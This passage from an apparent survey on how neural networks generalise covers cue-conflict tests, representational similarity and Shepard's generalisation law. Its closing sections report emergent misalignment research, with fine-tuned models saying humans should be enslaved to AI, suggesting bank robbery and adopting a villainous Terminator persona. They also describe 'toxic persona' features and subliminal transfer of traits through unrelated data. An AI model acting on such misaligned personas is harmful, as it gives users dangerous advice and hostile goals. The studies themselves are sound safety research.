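They also turned the two numbers into the colours of a circle and a square in an image. A ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. This probably explains part of the texture result, since the texture in those conflict images covered the whole picture. Hermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Tartaglini and others in which models followed shape more often as the background texture faded.

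Availability, when measured in a real network, isn't entirely separate from reliability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the correct label. The measure can also miss some shortcuts when there are several. In Waterbirds, a set of pictures where land birds and water birds mostly appear on matching backgrounds, it detected the shortcut that the network learned first but missed one that the network learned later.

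### Word order against sentence structure

Conflict tests can also use language, where the cues are not visible properties of a single item. To turn "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Both rules work for "your zebra does chuckle". The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules but all learn the main-clause rule, and concluded that people have an innate bias towards hierarchical structure.

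McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on questions that fitted both rules and tested them on questions that fitted only one. They trained 100 copies of each design from different random starts. Most of the networks were recurrent, which means they read a sentence one word at a time. GRU and LSTM networks are recurrent types that differ in how they store what they have read, and attention lets a network look back at earlier words. In a second task, the networks put past-tense sentences into the present. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", a network produces "swims" if it makes the verb agree with its subject, and "swim" if it makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. The table gives the median share of answers that followed the hierarchical rule.

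| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 5% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention, brackets marking the structure | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-based network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-based network, uninformative trees | 5% | 7% |

The GRU with attention seems to have a hierarchical bias if it is tested only on questions, but on the tense task it always made the verb agree with the nearest noun. One conflict test is therefore weak evidence of a general preference. Only the network that built its internal states along the correct tree for each sentence generalised hierarchically on both tasks. That network learned the linear rules equally well from data that supported them, so it wasn't forced to generalise hierarchically.

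Small details also had large effects. GRUs keep their internal values within fixed limits and LSTMs don't, which may make it easier for LSTMs to count word positions. When McCoy and colleagues added such limits to the LSTM with attention, its share of hierarchical questions rose from 5% to 43%. Copies of another design, trained from different random starts, ranged from 17% to 90%.

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a later test of whether models learn a counting rule or a hierarchical one. LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while transformers learned different rules depending on the random initialisation and the training settings. LSTMs had favoured linear order in both earlier tasks, so their preference seems to depend on the task.

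McCoy and colleagues suggested that generalising as people do may require some built-in structure, at least for a learner that has only text. Their networks started from random weights and were trained on a vocabulary of 75 words. Pretraining on ordinary text can produce a similar preference without built-in trees, but it takes a lot of text. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained to predict missing words, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

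They then fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks. In one, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the linguistic cue) and contained the word "the" (the surface cue), and no sentence labelled 0 had either. Each test sentence had only one of the two cues. A score of 1 meant that a model always followed the linguistic cue, and −1 that it always followed the surface cue. Warstadt and colleagues excluded models that couldn't learn a cue when it was the only one available, because a model that can't detect a cue will fail to use it whether or not it prefers the other one.

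Models with little pretraining could detect the linguistic cues but still followed the surface ones. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words favoured linguistic cues with some regularity. The researchers also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that supported only the linguistic rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to follow the linguistic rule, and the public RoBERTa needed few or none. Most of the pretraining therefore went into learning which features to use, rather than how to detect them. Because 30 billion words is far more than any child hears, the result doesn't settle what children need.

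### Choosing a cue and extending it

Two learners that find colour and shape equally easy can still generalise differently. One might generalise by rule, using the smallest set of properties that separates the labels and ignoring the rest. The other might generalise from exemplars, comparing each new item with remembered examples on every property. A conflict test can't distinguish them, because if neither learner favours a cue, both will follow each cue half the time.

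*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) uses three training sets and one test item to separate which cue a model follows from whether it learns a rule. In a version with the toy blocks, shape determines the label, colour is a distraction, and the test item is always the blue sphere.

| Condition | Stays put | Rolls off | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
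|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | blue cube | red sphere | undecided | undecided |
| Zero shot | red cube | red sphere | rolls off | rolls off |
| Partial exposure | red cube, blue cube | red sphere | rolls off | undecided |

In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen anything blue. Only shape separates the labels, and the blue sphere shares its shape with the red sphere but has nothing in common with the red cube, so both learners give the right answer. Partial exposure adds a blue cube. This confirms to the rule-based learner that colour doesn't matter, since cubes of both colours stay put. But it makes the exemplar-based learner's prediction worse, because the blue sphere now resembles the blue cube in colour as much as it resembles the red sphere in shape.

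With $A$ for accuracy on the held-out combination, the two measures are

$$\text{feature bias} = A_{\text{conflict}} - 0.5, \qquad \text{exemplar bias} = A_{\text{zero shot}} - A_{\text{partial}}$$

In the table, the rule-based learner has an exemplar bias of 0. The exemplar-based learner's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so it has an exemplar bias of 0.5.

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on points in a plane. A linear classifier, which can only learn a rule there, scored zero, a kernel method that predicts from nearby examples scored high, and neural networks fell in between. They then trained an LSTM to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the distraction. The LSTM classified 19.7% of held-out reviews correctly after cue-conflict training, 84% after zero-shot training and 30.1% after partial-exposure training. Its feature bias was therefore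 −0.3, which means the network learned the word more easily than the sentiment, and its exemplar bias was 0.54.

The same effect appeared in image networks trained on photographs of celebrities. In one test, experimenters trained a small ResNet to tell men from other people and kept blond men out of the training data. The network later classified 75.1% of the blond men correctly if the training data had contained no blond people, but only 60.2% if it had contained blond women. Across several pairs of properties, the distracting property hurt performance more when it was easier to learn, but the networks showed some exemplar bias even when neither property was easier.

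Partial exposure also creates a correlation between the two properties, which could explain the drop without any tendency to compare examples. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with another training set that had the same correlation of 0.58, and found no such drop. But that set reached the correlation by including some of the held-out combination, so the network may have done better because it had seen similar cases. The comparison shows that the correlation alone doesn't determine how a network generalises, but it may still have contributed to the original drop.

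Neither kind of generalisation is always better. Exemplar-based learners do badly on new combinations of familiar properties, while rule-based learners do badly on rare exceptions because they apply the same rule everywhere.

### Examples in the prompt and facts in the weights

A language model can get information from its training, which changes its weights, or from the prompt, which doesn't. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (Chan et al., 2022) applied the partial-exposure test to both. Small transformers trained on artificial data generalised in a mostly rule-based way from information in their weights and in a mostly exemplar-based way from information in the prompt. Language models pretrained on ordinary text, however, generalised from prompts in a largely rule-based way, and larger models were more rule-based. The tendency to generalise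 by rule from a prompt therefore seems to depend on the pretraining data as well as the architecture.

The two sources also differ in which conclusions a model can draw. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, which they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed it, the models gave his name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models can usually reverse a fact if it is in the prompt.

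The tangent kernel between the two directions can be near zero even though they express the same fact, so training on one need not affect the other. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can use both the name and the title, whichever comes first.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either in a prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that models usually handled reversals and simple deductions more flexibly from the prompt. But fine-tuned models could sometimes handle reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuned models also generalised better when the researchers first had a model draw inferences from the facts in a prompt, then added those inferences to the training data.

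Models can also combine facts that they learned separately. In *Connecting the dots*, researchers fine-tuned a chat model on the distances between known cities and one identified only as "City 50337". No single document identified the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its food. Models were much less reliable at this than at predicting more distances. Success also depends on the type of inference. *Which relations can be generalized implicitly* discusses work by Wang and others (2024), who kept training small transformers long after they had fitted their training data. The models learned to compare stored facts even for out-of-distribution cases, but they could chain two facts only for cases like those in training.

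Prompts can be ambiguous in the same way as training sets. *Task ambiguity in humans and language models* tested people and models on prompts that left the task partly open. The largest models trained with human feedback did as well as people or better, though every model did worse than an ideal Bayesian learner. Fine-tuning ordinary language models on a few sets of examples that showed the intended generalisation made them much better at new ambiguous tasks.

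Training can also force a model to depend on the prompt. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trained transformers on lists of facts about how pairs of symbols combine, and gave the symbols new meanings in every list. Earlier models trained on arithmetic with fixed symbols had represented numbers as positions on circles. The transformers given changing symbols instead learned general strategies, such as recognising the element that leaves others unchanged, or ruling out answers that the listed facts had already used. The paper reports that they also generalised to kinds of algebra absent from training.

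### When two complete rules fit

In most conflict tests, people want the model to follow one particular cue. A set of experiments with mathematical groups had no such preference. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third and obeys certain laws. If the group is finite, a multiplication table can list every result. The experimenters trained networks only on the entries where the tables of two groups of the same size agreed. A network that fits those entries perfectly can complete the table as either group, or as neither.

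Two groups of six elements illustrate this. In both, each element consists of a number (0, 1 or 2) and a switch (0 or 1). The first group's operation adds the numbers, taking the remainder after division by 3, and adds the switches, taking the remainder after division by 2. The second group's operation does the same, except that it subtracts the second number when the first element's switch is 1. The operations agree on the 18 of 36 pairs where the first switch is 0, and on another six where the second number is 0, because adding and subtracting 0 give the same result. A learner that saw only those 24 entries would have no evidence about whether (1, 1) combined with (1, 0) is (2, 1), as in the first group, or (0, 1), as in the second.

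The actual experiments used larger groups. In one, the two groups had 120 elements each and agreed on 55% of their entries. The experimenters trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. About 4% learned to complete the table as the first group and about 6% as the second. The other 90% or so fitted the training entries but completed neither table. When the experimenters instead trained networks on a random 60% of the shared entries, the networks always learned the rest of the shared part. The networks had learned something that generalised within the training distribution, but it usually wasn't either of the operations a mathematician would consider natural.

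A larger experiment used two groups of 24 elements and 10,000 networks. This time the networks clearly favoured one group, with 6.5% completing it and only 0.5% completing the other. Networks that completed the favoured group tended to have smaller weights and to score as simpler on a measure of how precisely their weights had to be set, as simplicity bias would predict. But these measures were correlated with each other and with the training loss, so the experimenters couldn't tell which of them mattered. They also found no measure of the groups themselves that predicted which one networks would favour.

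They also tested whether networks keep a rule after learning it. They trained networks on examples from the whole table of one group until the networks had learned it, then continued training on the shared entries alone. About 7% of the networks began getting some of the other entries wrong while still making no mistakes on the shared ones, and a few of these later recovered. Continued training on ambiguous data can therefore change how a model generalises without changing its answers on that data.

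## Similarity in internal representations and in human judgement

Researchers can infer a model's similarities from its answers in a conflict test. They can also look for them inside the model by showing it a set of inputs, recording one layer's activations for each input, and calculating how alike the activations are for every pair. They can then compare the resulting table of scores with one from another network or one made from people's judgements. The two networks can have different numbers of units, because each table has one row and one column per input.

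### Comparing two networks

Suppose two networks each have a layer with two units, and code colour $c$ and shape $s$ as 1 or −1, as in the earlier block models. The activations are $(c, 2s)$ in network A and $(2c, s)$ in network B. The dot product of two blocks' activations measures how alike they are. (The neural tangent kernel does the same with gradients.)

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
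| Blue cube, blue sphere | −3 | 3 |
| Blue cube, red cube | 3 | −3 |
| Blue cube, red sphere | −5 | −5 |
| Blue sphere, red cube | −5 | −5 |
| Blue sphere, red sphere | 3 | −3 |
| Red cube, red sphere | −3 | 3 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the correlation between two such columns. It often uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores and is 0.5 for the columns here. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses RSA to compare networks with people.

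Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, uses the sizes of the scores as well. Let $K$ and $L$ be the full tables, including each item's score with itself. Centring them, written $\bar K$ and $\bar L$, removes the effect of any constant added to all the activations. Then

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

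which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. In the example, each block's score with itself is 5 and centring changes nothing, so the result is $128/272$, or about 0.47. Both measures therefore find moderate agreement, although the two networks disagree about whether a blue cube is more like a red cube or a blue sphere. Part of the agreement comes from the pairs that differ in both colour and shape, which both networks treat as least alike.

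*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains that CKA doesn't change if one rotates the activations or multiplies them all by the same number, but it can change if one stretches them in a single direction. An older measure, SVCCA, ignores that kind of stretching too. It would count A and B as identical, because doubling A's colour unit and halving its shape unit gives B. Goodman's question, "similar in what respect?", therefore also applies to representations. The choice of layer matters too. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images with text did so in their middle layers.

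### How generalisation falls off with distance

Psychologists measure similarity by teaching a person or animal to respond to one stimulus, such as a tone, and then recording how often the response carries over to others. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, used such data to place stimuli in a "psychological space", where stimuli are closer together if responses carry over between them more often. He reported that the probability of generalising falls roughly exponentially with distance. If half of the responses carry over at a distance of 1, a quarter do at 2 and an eighth at 3.

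Shepard derived this from an idea about natural kinds. If an animal finds that one berry is edible, other berries of the same kind probably are too. The kind occupies some region of the space, but the animal knows only that the region includes the first berry. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths later restated the argument as Bayesian inference. In their example, a doctor knows that one healthy patient has a hormone level of 60 and wants to know which other levels are healthy.

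1. The hypotheses are all the intervals that could be the healthy range. The prior weight of an interval depends on its length but not on its position.
2. The observation gives a weight of zero to every interval that doesn't contain 60.
3. The probability that another level $y$ is healthy is the total weight of the remaining intervals that contain $y$:

$$P(y \text{ is healthy} \mid x) = \sum_{h \text{ contains } y} P(h \mid x)$$

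An interval of length $s$ can slide a distance $s$ while still containing $x$. For a distance $s-d$ of that slide, it also contains a given point $d$ away. If $p(s)$ is the prior on lengths, the probability of generalising over a distance $d$ is therefore

$$g(d) = \frac{\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,p(s)\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s\,p(s)\,ds}$$

With $p(s) = \mu e^{-\mu s}$, the top integral is $e^{-\mu d}/\mu$ and the bottom one is $1/\mu$, so $g(d) = e^{-\mu d}$. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, describe this $p(s)$ as the natural prior for someone who knows nothing about the region's size in advance, and add that any reasonable prior gives an approximately exponential curve.

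Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended the argument to several examples. If the doctor's healthy patients are a random sample, an interval of length $s$ gives each observed level a probability density of $1/s$, and $n$ observations a density of $1/s^n$. Short intervals therefore gain weight as examples accumulate, which they call the size principle. Suppose the observed levels are 58, 59 and 60. The interval from 58 to 70 is six times as long as the one from 58 to 60, so its likelihood is only $1/216$ as high. If the levels are 30, 50 and 60, the likelihood of the interval from 30 to 70 is 42% as high as that of the one from 30 to 60, so the doctor should be much more willing to call 70 healthy in this case.

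The hypotheses don't have to be intervals. If 60 is an example of a mathematical concept, the candidates include "even number" and "multiple of ten", and 50 is a better guess than 51 even though 51 is closer. The formula then adds up the weights of the properties that two items share, much like the weighted kernel in the ugly duckling discussion, and equal weights would again make all new items equally likely. Shepard's curve therefore depends on assuming that kinds occupy connected regions, which is an inductive bias.

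The evidence for an exponential law is mixed. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* found the predicted curve for both distance and direction from a landmark, a fairly strong test because the scales came from theory. But Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, point out that experimental curves are often Gaussian, and Nosofsky (1988) reports a Gaussian relation in data on how people categorise. The difference matters because a Gaussian is nearly flat close to the trained stimulus, where an exponential falls fastest. Gentner also objects to the Bayesian version, arguing that people often judge $A$ to be more like $B$ than $B$ is like $A$, and that the formula predicts these asymmetries in the wrong direction. The claim that generalisation declines with psychological distance looks much safer than any claim about the exact curve.

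### The odd one out

Experimenters compare vision models with people by showing three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. The choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair. For a model, experimenters take the dot product of its activations for each pair of pictures, and the pair with the highest score counts as the most similar. Given a blue cube, a blue sphere and a red cube, network A would choose the blue sphere as the odd one out and network B the red cube.

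In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of picking the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture.

Muttenthaler, Greff, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) studied such mismatches on a larger scale in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, and retrained models to reduce them. The human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers that 12,340 people gave about 1,854 pictures. A large model retrained directly on so few pictures would overfit them and lose earlier skills.

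The researchers instead froze SigLIP, a large pretrained model, and learned a linear adjustment to its activations, $x' = Wx + b$. They trained the adjustment to match people's choices, including how uncertain people were about each set of three. A penalty pushed $W$ towards a uniform rescaling, so that close neighbours stayed close. This "teacher" gave the human answer 61.7% of the time on THINGS pictures, where disagreement among people limits the best possible score to about 66.7%.

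The teacher then labelled ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs. Each set had two photographs from one cluster of similar images and one from another. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each choice. If $S_{ij}$ is the dot product for images $i$ and $j$, the probability that a model treats $a$ and $b$ as the closest pair is

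$$q(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}+e^{S_{ik}/\tau}+e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest score.

To test the students, the team collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of comparison. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the majority of participants; guessing would score 33%.

| Comparison | Models before | Models after | Individual people |
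|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within a category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest improvement was on broad categories, where one image classifier had started close to chance. A model can beat individual people on this measure because people often disagree with the majority. Within categories, the best student did no better than the best original model. The multimodal language models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as the better original vision models or slightly higher, but well below the students.

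Retraining also changed which images were close together. In one classifier, lizards had been near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but afterwards they were near other animals. If such a model learns the label "animal" from a photograph of a lizard, it is more likely to extend that label to a dog than to a plant.

The researchers tested this kind of generalisation by training a linear classifier on each model's activations, with only one labelled photograph per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The students also did better when training and test images came from different subgroups of the same categories. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, they gained up to 9.5 percentage points.

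These results are good evidence that changing a model's similarities can improve its generalisation, but weaker evidence that human similarities in particular helped. The teacher was already a strong vision model, so imitating it may have helped the students regardless of the human data. An earlier adjustment that matched human judgements slightly better also did worse on other tasks than one designed to preserve local neighbourhoods. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models take no account of context, which is why Goodman's pilot and passenger group bags differently.

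### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis: as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models have different architectures or one learns from images and another from text. If this is right, the similarities that large models generalise along may depend less and less on who built them.

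The main evidence was that more capable models agree more about which inputs are near each other. One measure of this, mutual nearest neighbours, is the share of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For the toy blocks with $k=1$, each block's nearest neighbour is the one of the same shape in network A and the one of the same colour in network B. The overlap is zero, although CKA was 0.47, so two models can look quite similar on one measure and completely different on another.

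*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that greater width or depth can raise similarity scores even without real convergence. Depth matters partly because researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so a high score by luck is more likely with the larger networks. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs between the two networks and used the resulting scores as a chance baseline.

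After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models mostly disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but it remained for measures of shared neighbours, even when the distances to those neighbours didn't match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ not only in being local or global but also in what they compare.

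Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction could have removed the global trend because it was applied to a maximum over layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what models converge to. The evidence so far supports increasing agreement about neighbours, but not a single shared structure.

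Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the shared structure is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence between models. The retrained vision models with different training objectives had dissimilar representations at first, which became much more similar because the models all learned from the same teacher. Large models that share much of their training data could converge for a similar reason, and would then share the data's blind spots.

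### The same representation with different answers

A network's later layers also affect how it generalises. Suppose two networks have an identical hidden layer with activations $(c, s)$, so their CKA at that layer is 1. If one outputs $c$ and the other outputs $s$, both correctly label the blue cube 1 and the red sphere −1, but they give the blue sphere opposite labels.

Conversely, networks with different representations can compute the same function. Network A can compute $c+s$ by giving its colour unit a weight of 1 and its shape unit a weight of 0.5, and network B can do so with the weights swapped. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) proves that both kinds of mismatch occur in deep linear networks. Robustness to small random changes in the weights forced the representation to fit the task, but low generalisation error did not. *When Does Closeness in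 Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) likewise shows that models with almost identical output probabilities can have dissimilar representations.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. It uses a stricter definition of representational similarity, based on whether the whole input can be reconstructed from the representation. If two representations both preserve everything, any task possible from one is possible from the other. That doesn't mean a network will learn the same solution from a few examples. Networks A and B both preserve colour and shape, but they differ in scale, and this difference reversed the first block model's prediction for the blue sphere.

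Shepard and Kannappan's simulation shows the effect of training the output layer while the representation stays fixed. They used 20 inputs arranged in a row, like tones of increasing pitch. Each hidden unit responded to a range of neighbouring inputs, and the connections to units with wider ranges were exponentially weaker. The hidden units thus represented Shepard's possible regions. In the early experiments, training changed only the connections from these units to the response.

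After training on input 10, the response fell off exponentially on both sides of that input. Rewarding the response to input 12 added a second peak, and then withholding the reward for input 9 produced a sharp drop between 9 and 10. The hidden layer was the same throughout, so comparing that layer with RSA or CKA would have given a perfect match between networks that generalised differently.

In a further experiment, the hidden layer also learned. The network learned ten responses in turn, each with inputs 10 to 14 as the positive cases, and then a new response from input 10 alone. The new response fell off more sharply at the old boundaries, so the earlier training had changed which inputs the network treated as alike. This change was much slower than learning the responses. The simulation had only 20 inputs, so it can't show how large either effect is in a modern network.

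## What fine-tuned language models generalise along

Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model on a few thousand health questions, each with a confident and dangerous answer. The model could learn to give dangerous answers about health. It could also learn to give them on any topic, to write in a short and confident style, or to treat questions of this form as requests for bad advice. All of these fit the training data, so only a conflict test can distinguish them.

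The model might also learn a character trait. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of people, and knowing what kind of person is writing helps predict what comes next. A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour in a language model that fits a short description of character, such as "reckless" or "flattering". Someone who gives reckless advice about medicines is probably reckless about electrical wiring too. A model that groups prompts by what such a person would say will therefore generalise dangerous answers from medicine to wiring, although the two topics share few words.

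### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code and answers with security flaws. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the later journal article, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that humans should be enslaved to AI, to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

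*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up on how fine-tuning weakens safety training, reports that the effect did not arise in two controls. In one, the training code was secure. In the other, it was insecure but the prompts presented it as educational. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect. The educational framing changes what an answer implies about the person giving it, since a teacher who supplies a flawed example on request is not harming anyone.

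Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight other domains, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, but the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

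Wang and colleagues also found the effect when they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets a score for each. They gave wrong answers higher scores. A score carries much less information than a complete answer, so they suspect that the training drew on a pattern the model already had. The type of misalignment varied with the training data. Models trained on code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

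### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They added each one to the original model's activations and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

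The strongest feature was most active on pretraining text in which morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the models' misalignment scores were still zero.

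This suggests an explanation for the broad effect. Making a villainous persona more active lowers the training loss because it raises the probability of bad code or bad advice. It also makes other kinds of bad behaviour associated with the persona more likely.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and lowered them in misaligned models almost to their original levels. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

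Steering shows that the features can cause misaligned behaviour. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning selects a character, because the researchers chose the features for their effect on misalignment and interpreted them afterwards from sample texts. Several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues kept concern sarcasm or descriptions of what not to do. These also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned to give the opposite of good advice.

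Retraining gives further evidence about what the model treats as alike. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice. After 35 small steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% reached by retraining on secure code. Correct health advice therefore removed most of the misalignment that insecure code had caused, despite the change of topic. But topic also mattered, because with longer training the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

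### Old bird names and other weird generalisations

Behaviours other than misalignment also spread in this way. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described what they called weird generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the model answers with a 19th-century name that people no longer use. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

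The names came from a book published in 1838, when there were 26 states. There were 38 states only from 1876 to 1889. The model had apparently learned a loose idea of the 19th century rather than the perspective of a reader of that book. Betley and colleagues likewise say they don't use "persona" to mean a single coherent character.

Their other datasets produced equally broad effects. Training on German names for cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes made it give partisan answers about politics. In that case, features for Israel in general became more active, while features for Israeli food did not.

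Adopting a persona can even make a model behave in the opposite way to its training data. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's robot, although the training data never mentioned that year.

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the assistant has a 19th-century persona, and $B$ the hypothesis that it has one only when someone asks about birds. An ordinary modern assistant would almost never give only outdated names, so the data $D$ count heavily against that. But $H$ and $B$ predict the data equally well, which leaves

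$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(H)}{P(B)} \approx \frac{P(H)}{P(B)}$$

The outcome depends on the prior, as it did for green and grue. Pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers, and presumably none who sound 19th-century only when they discuss birds. Betley and colleagues also cite Turner and others (2025), who found that narrow misalignment needs a larger parameter norm than broad misalignment to fit the same training data equally well. They note that this explanation is after the fact and doesn't let them predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

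In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to answer as the $n$th American president when a string of digits contained $n$ in a fixed position, and tested them on presidents they had left out. The runs differed only in their random seed, but some went from chance to perfect accuracy on the missing presidents and others failed. The training loss showed no matching change.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

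In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes data that don't mention it, and a "student" model that trains on the data acquires the trait. Unlike in the cases so far, a reader can't see a connection between the data and the trait, even in hindsight. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and others, in which traits such as a liking for owls passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. The teacher and student had to share an initialisation.

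The gradient formula for a single training step suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\delta$. Write $g = \nabla_\theta f(x')$ for the student's gradient on some input $x'$, such as a request for numbers. The teacher's output there differs from the student's by about $g\cdot\delta$. With half the squared error as the loss, one step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

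$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(g\cdot\delta)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta\cdot\delta = \eta\,(g\cdot\delta)^2 \ge 0$$

Whatever the input is about, the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, and they usually move closer. The same weights produce the student's answers to questions about owls, so those answers can change too. If the student started from unrelated weights, $\delta$ would not be small and the approximation would fail. The calculation does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, because a small step toward the teacher's weights can leave a given answer unchanged.

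Whether a model picks up a trait from training examples can also depend on what else is in the training set. Clarke and colleagues found that examples with little effect on their own can have a large effect when ordinary examples of the same task are added. The original examples all share some feature, such as a user's name, and the added ones lack both that feature and the trait. The model then shows the trait mainly when the feature is present.

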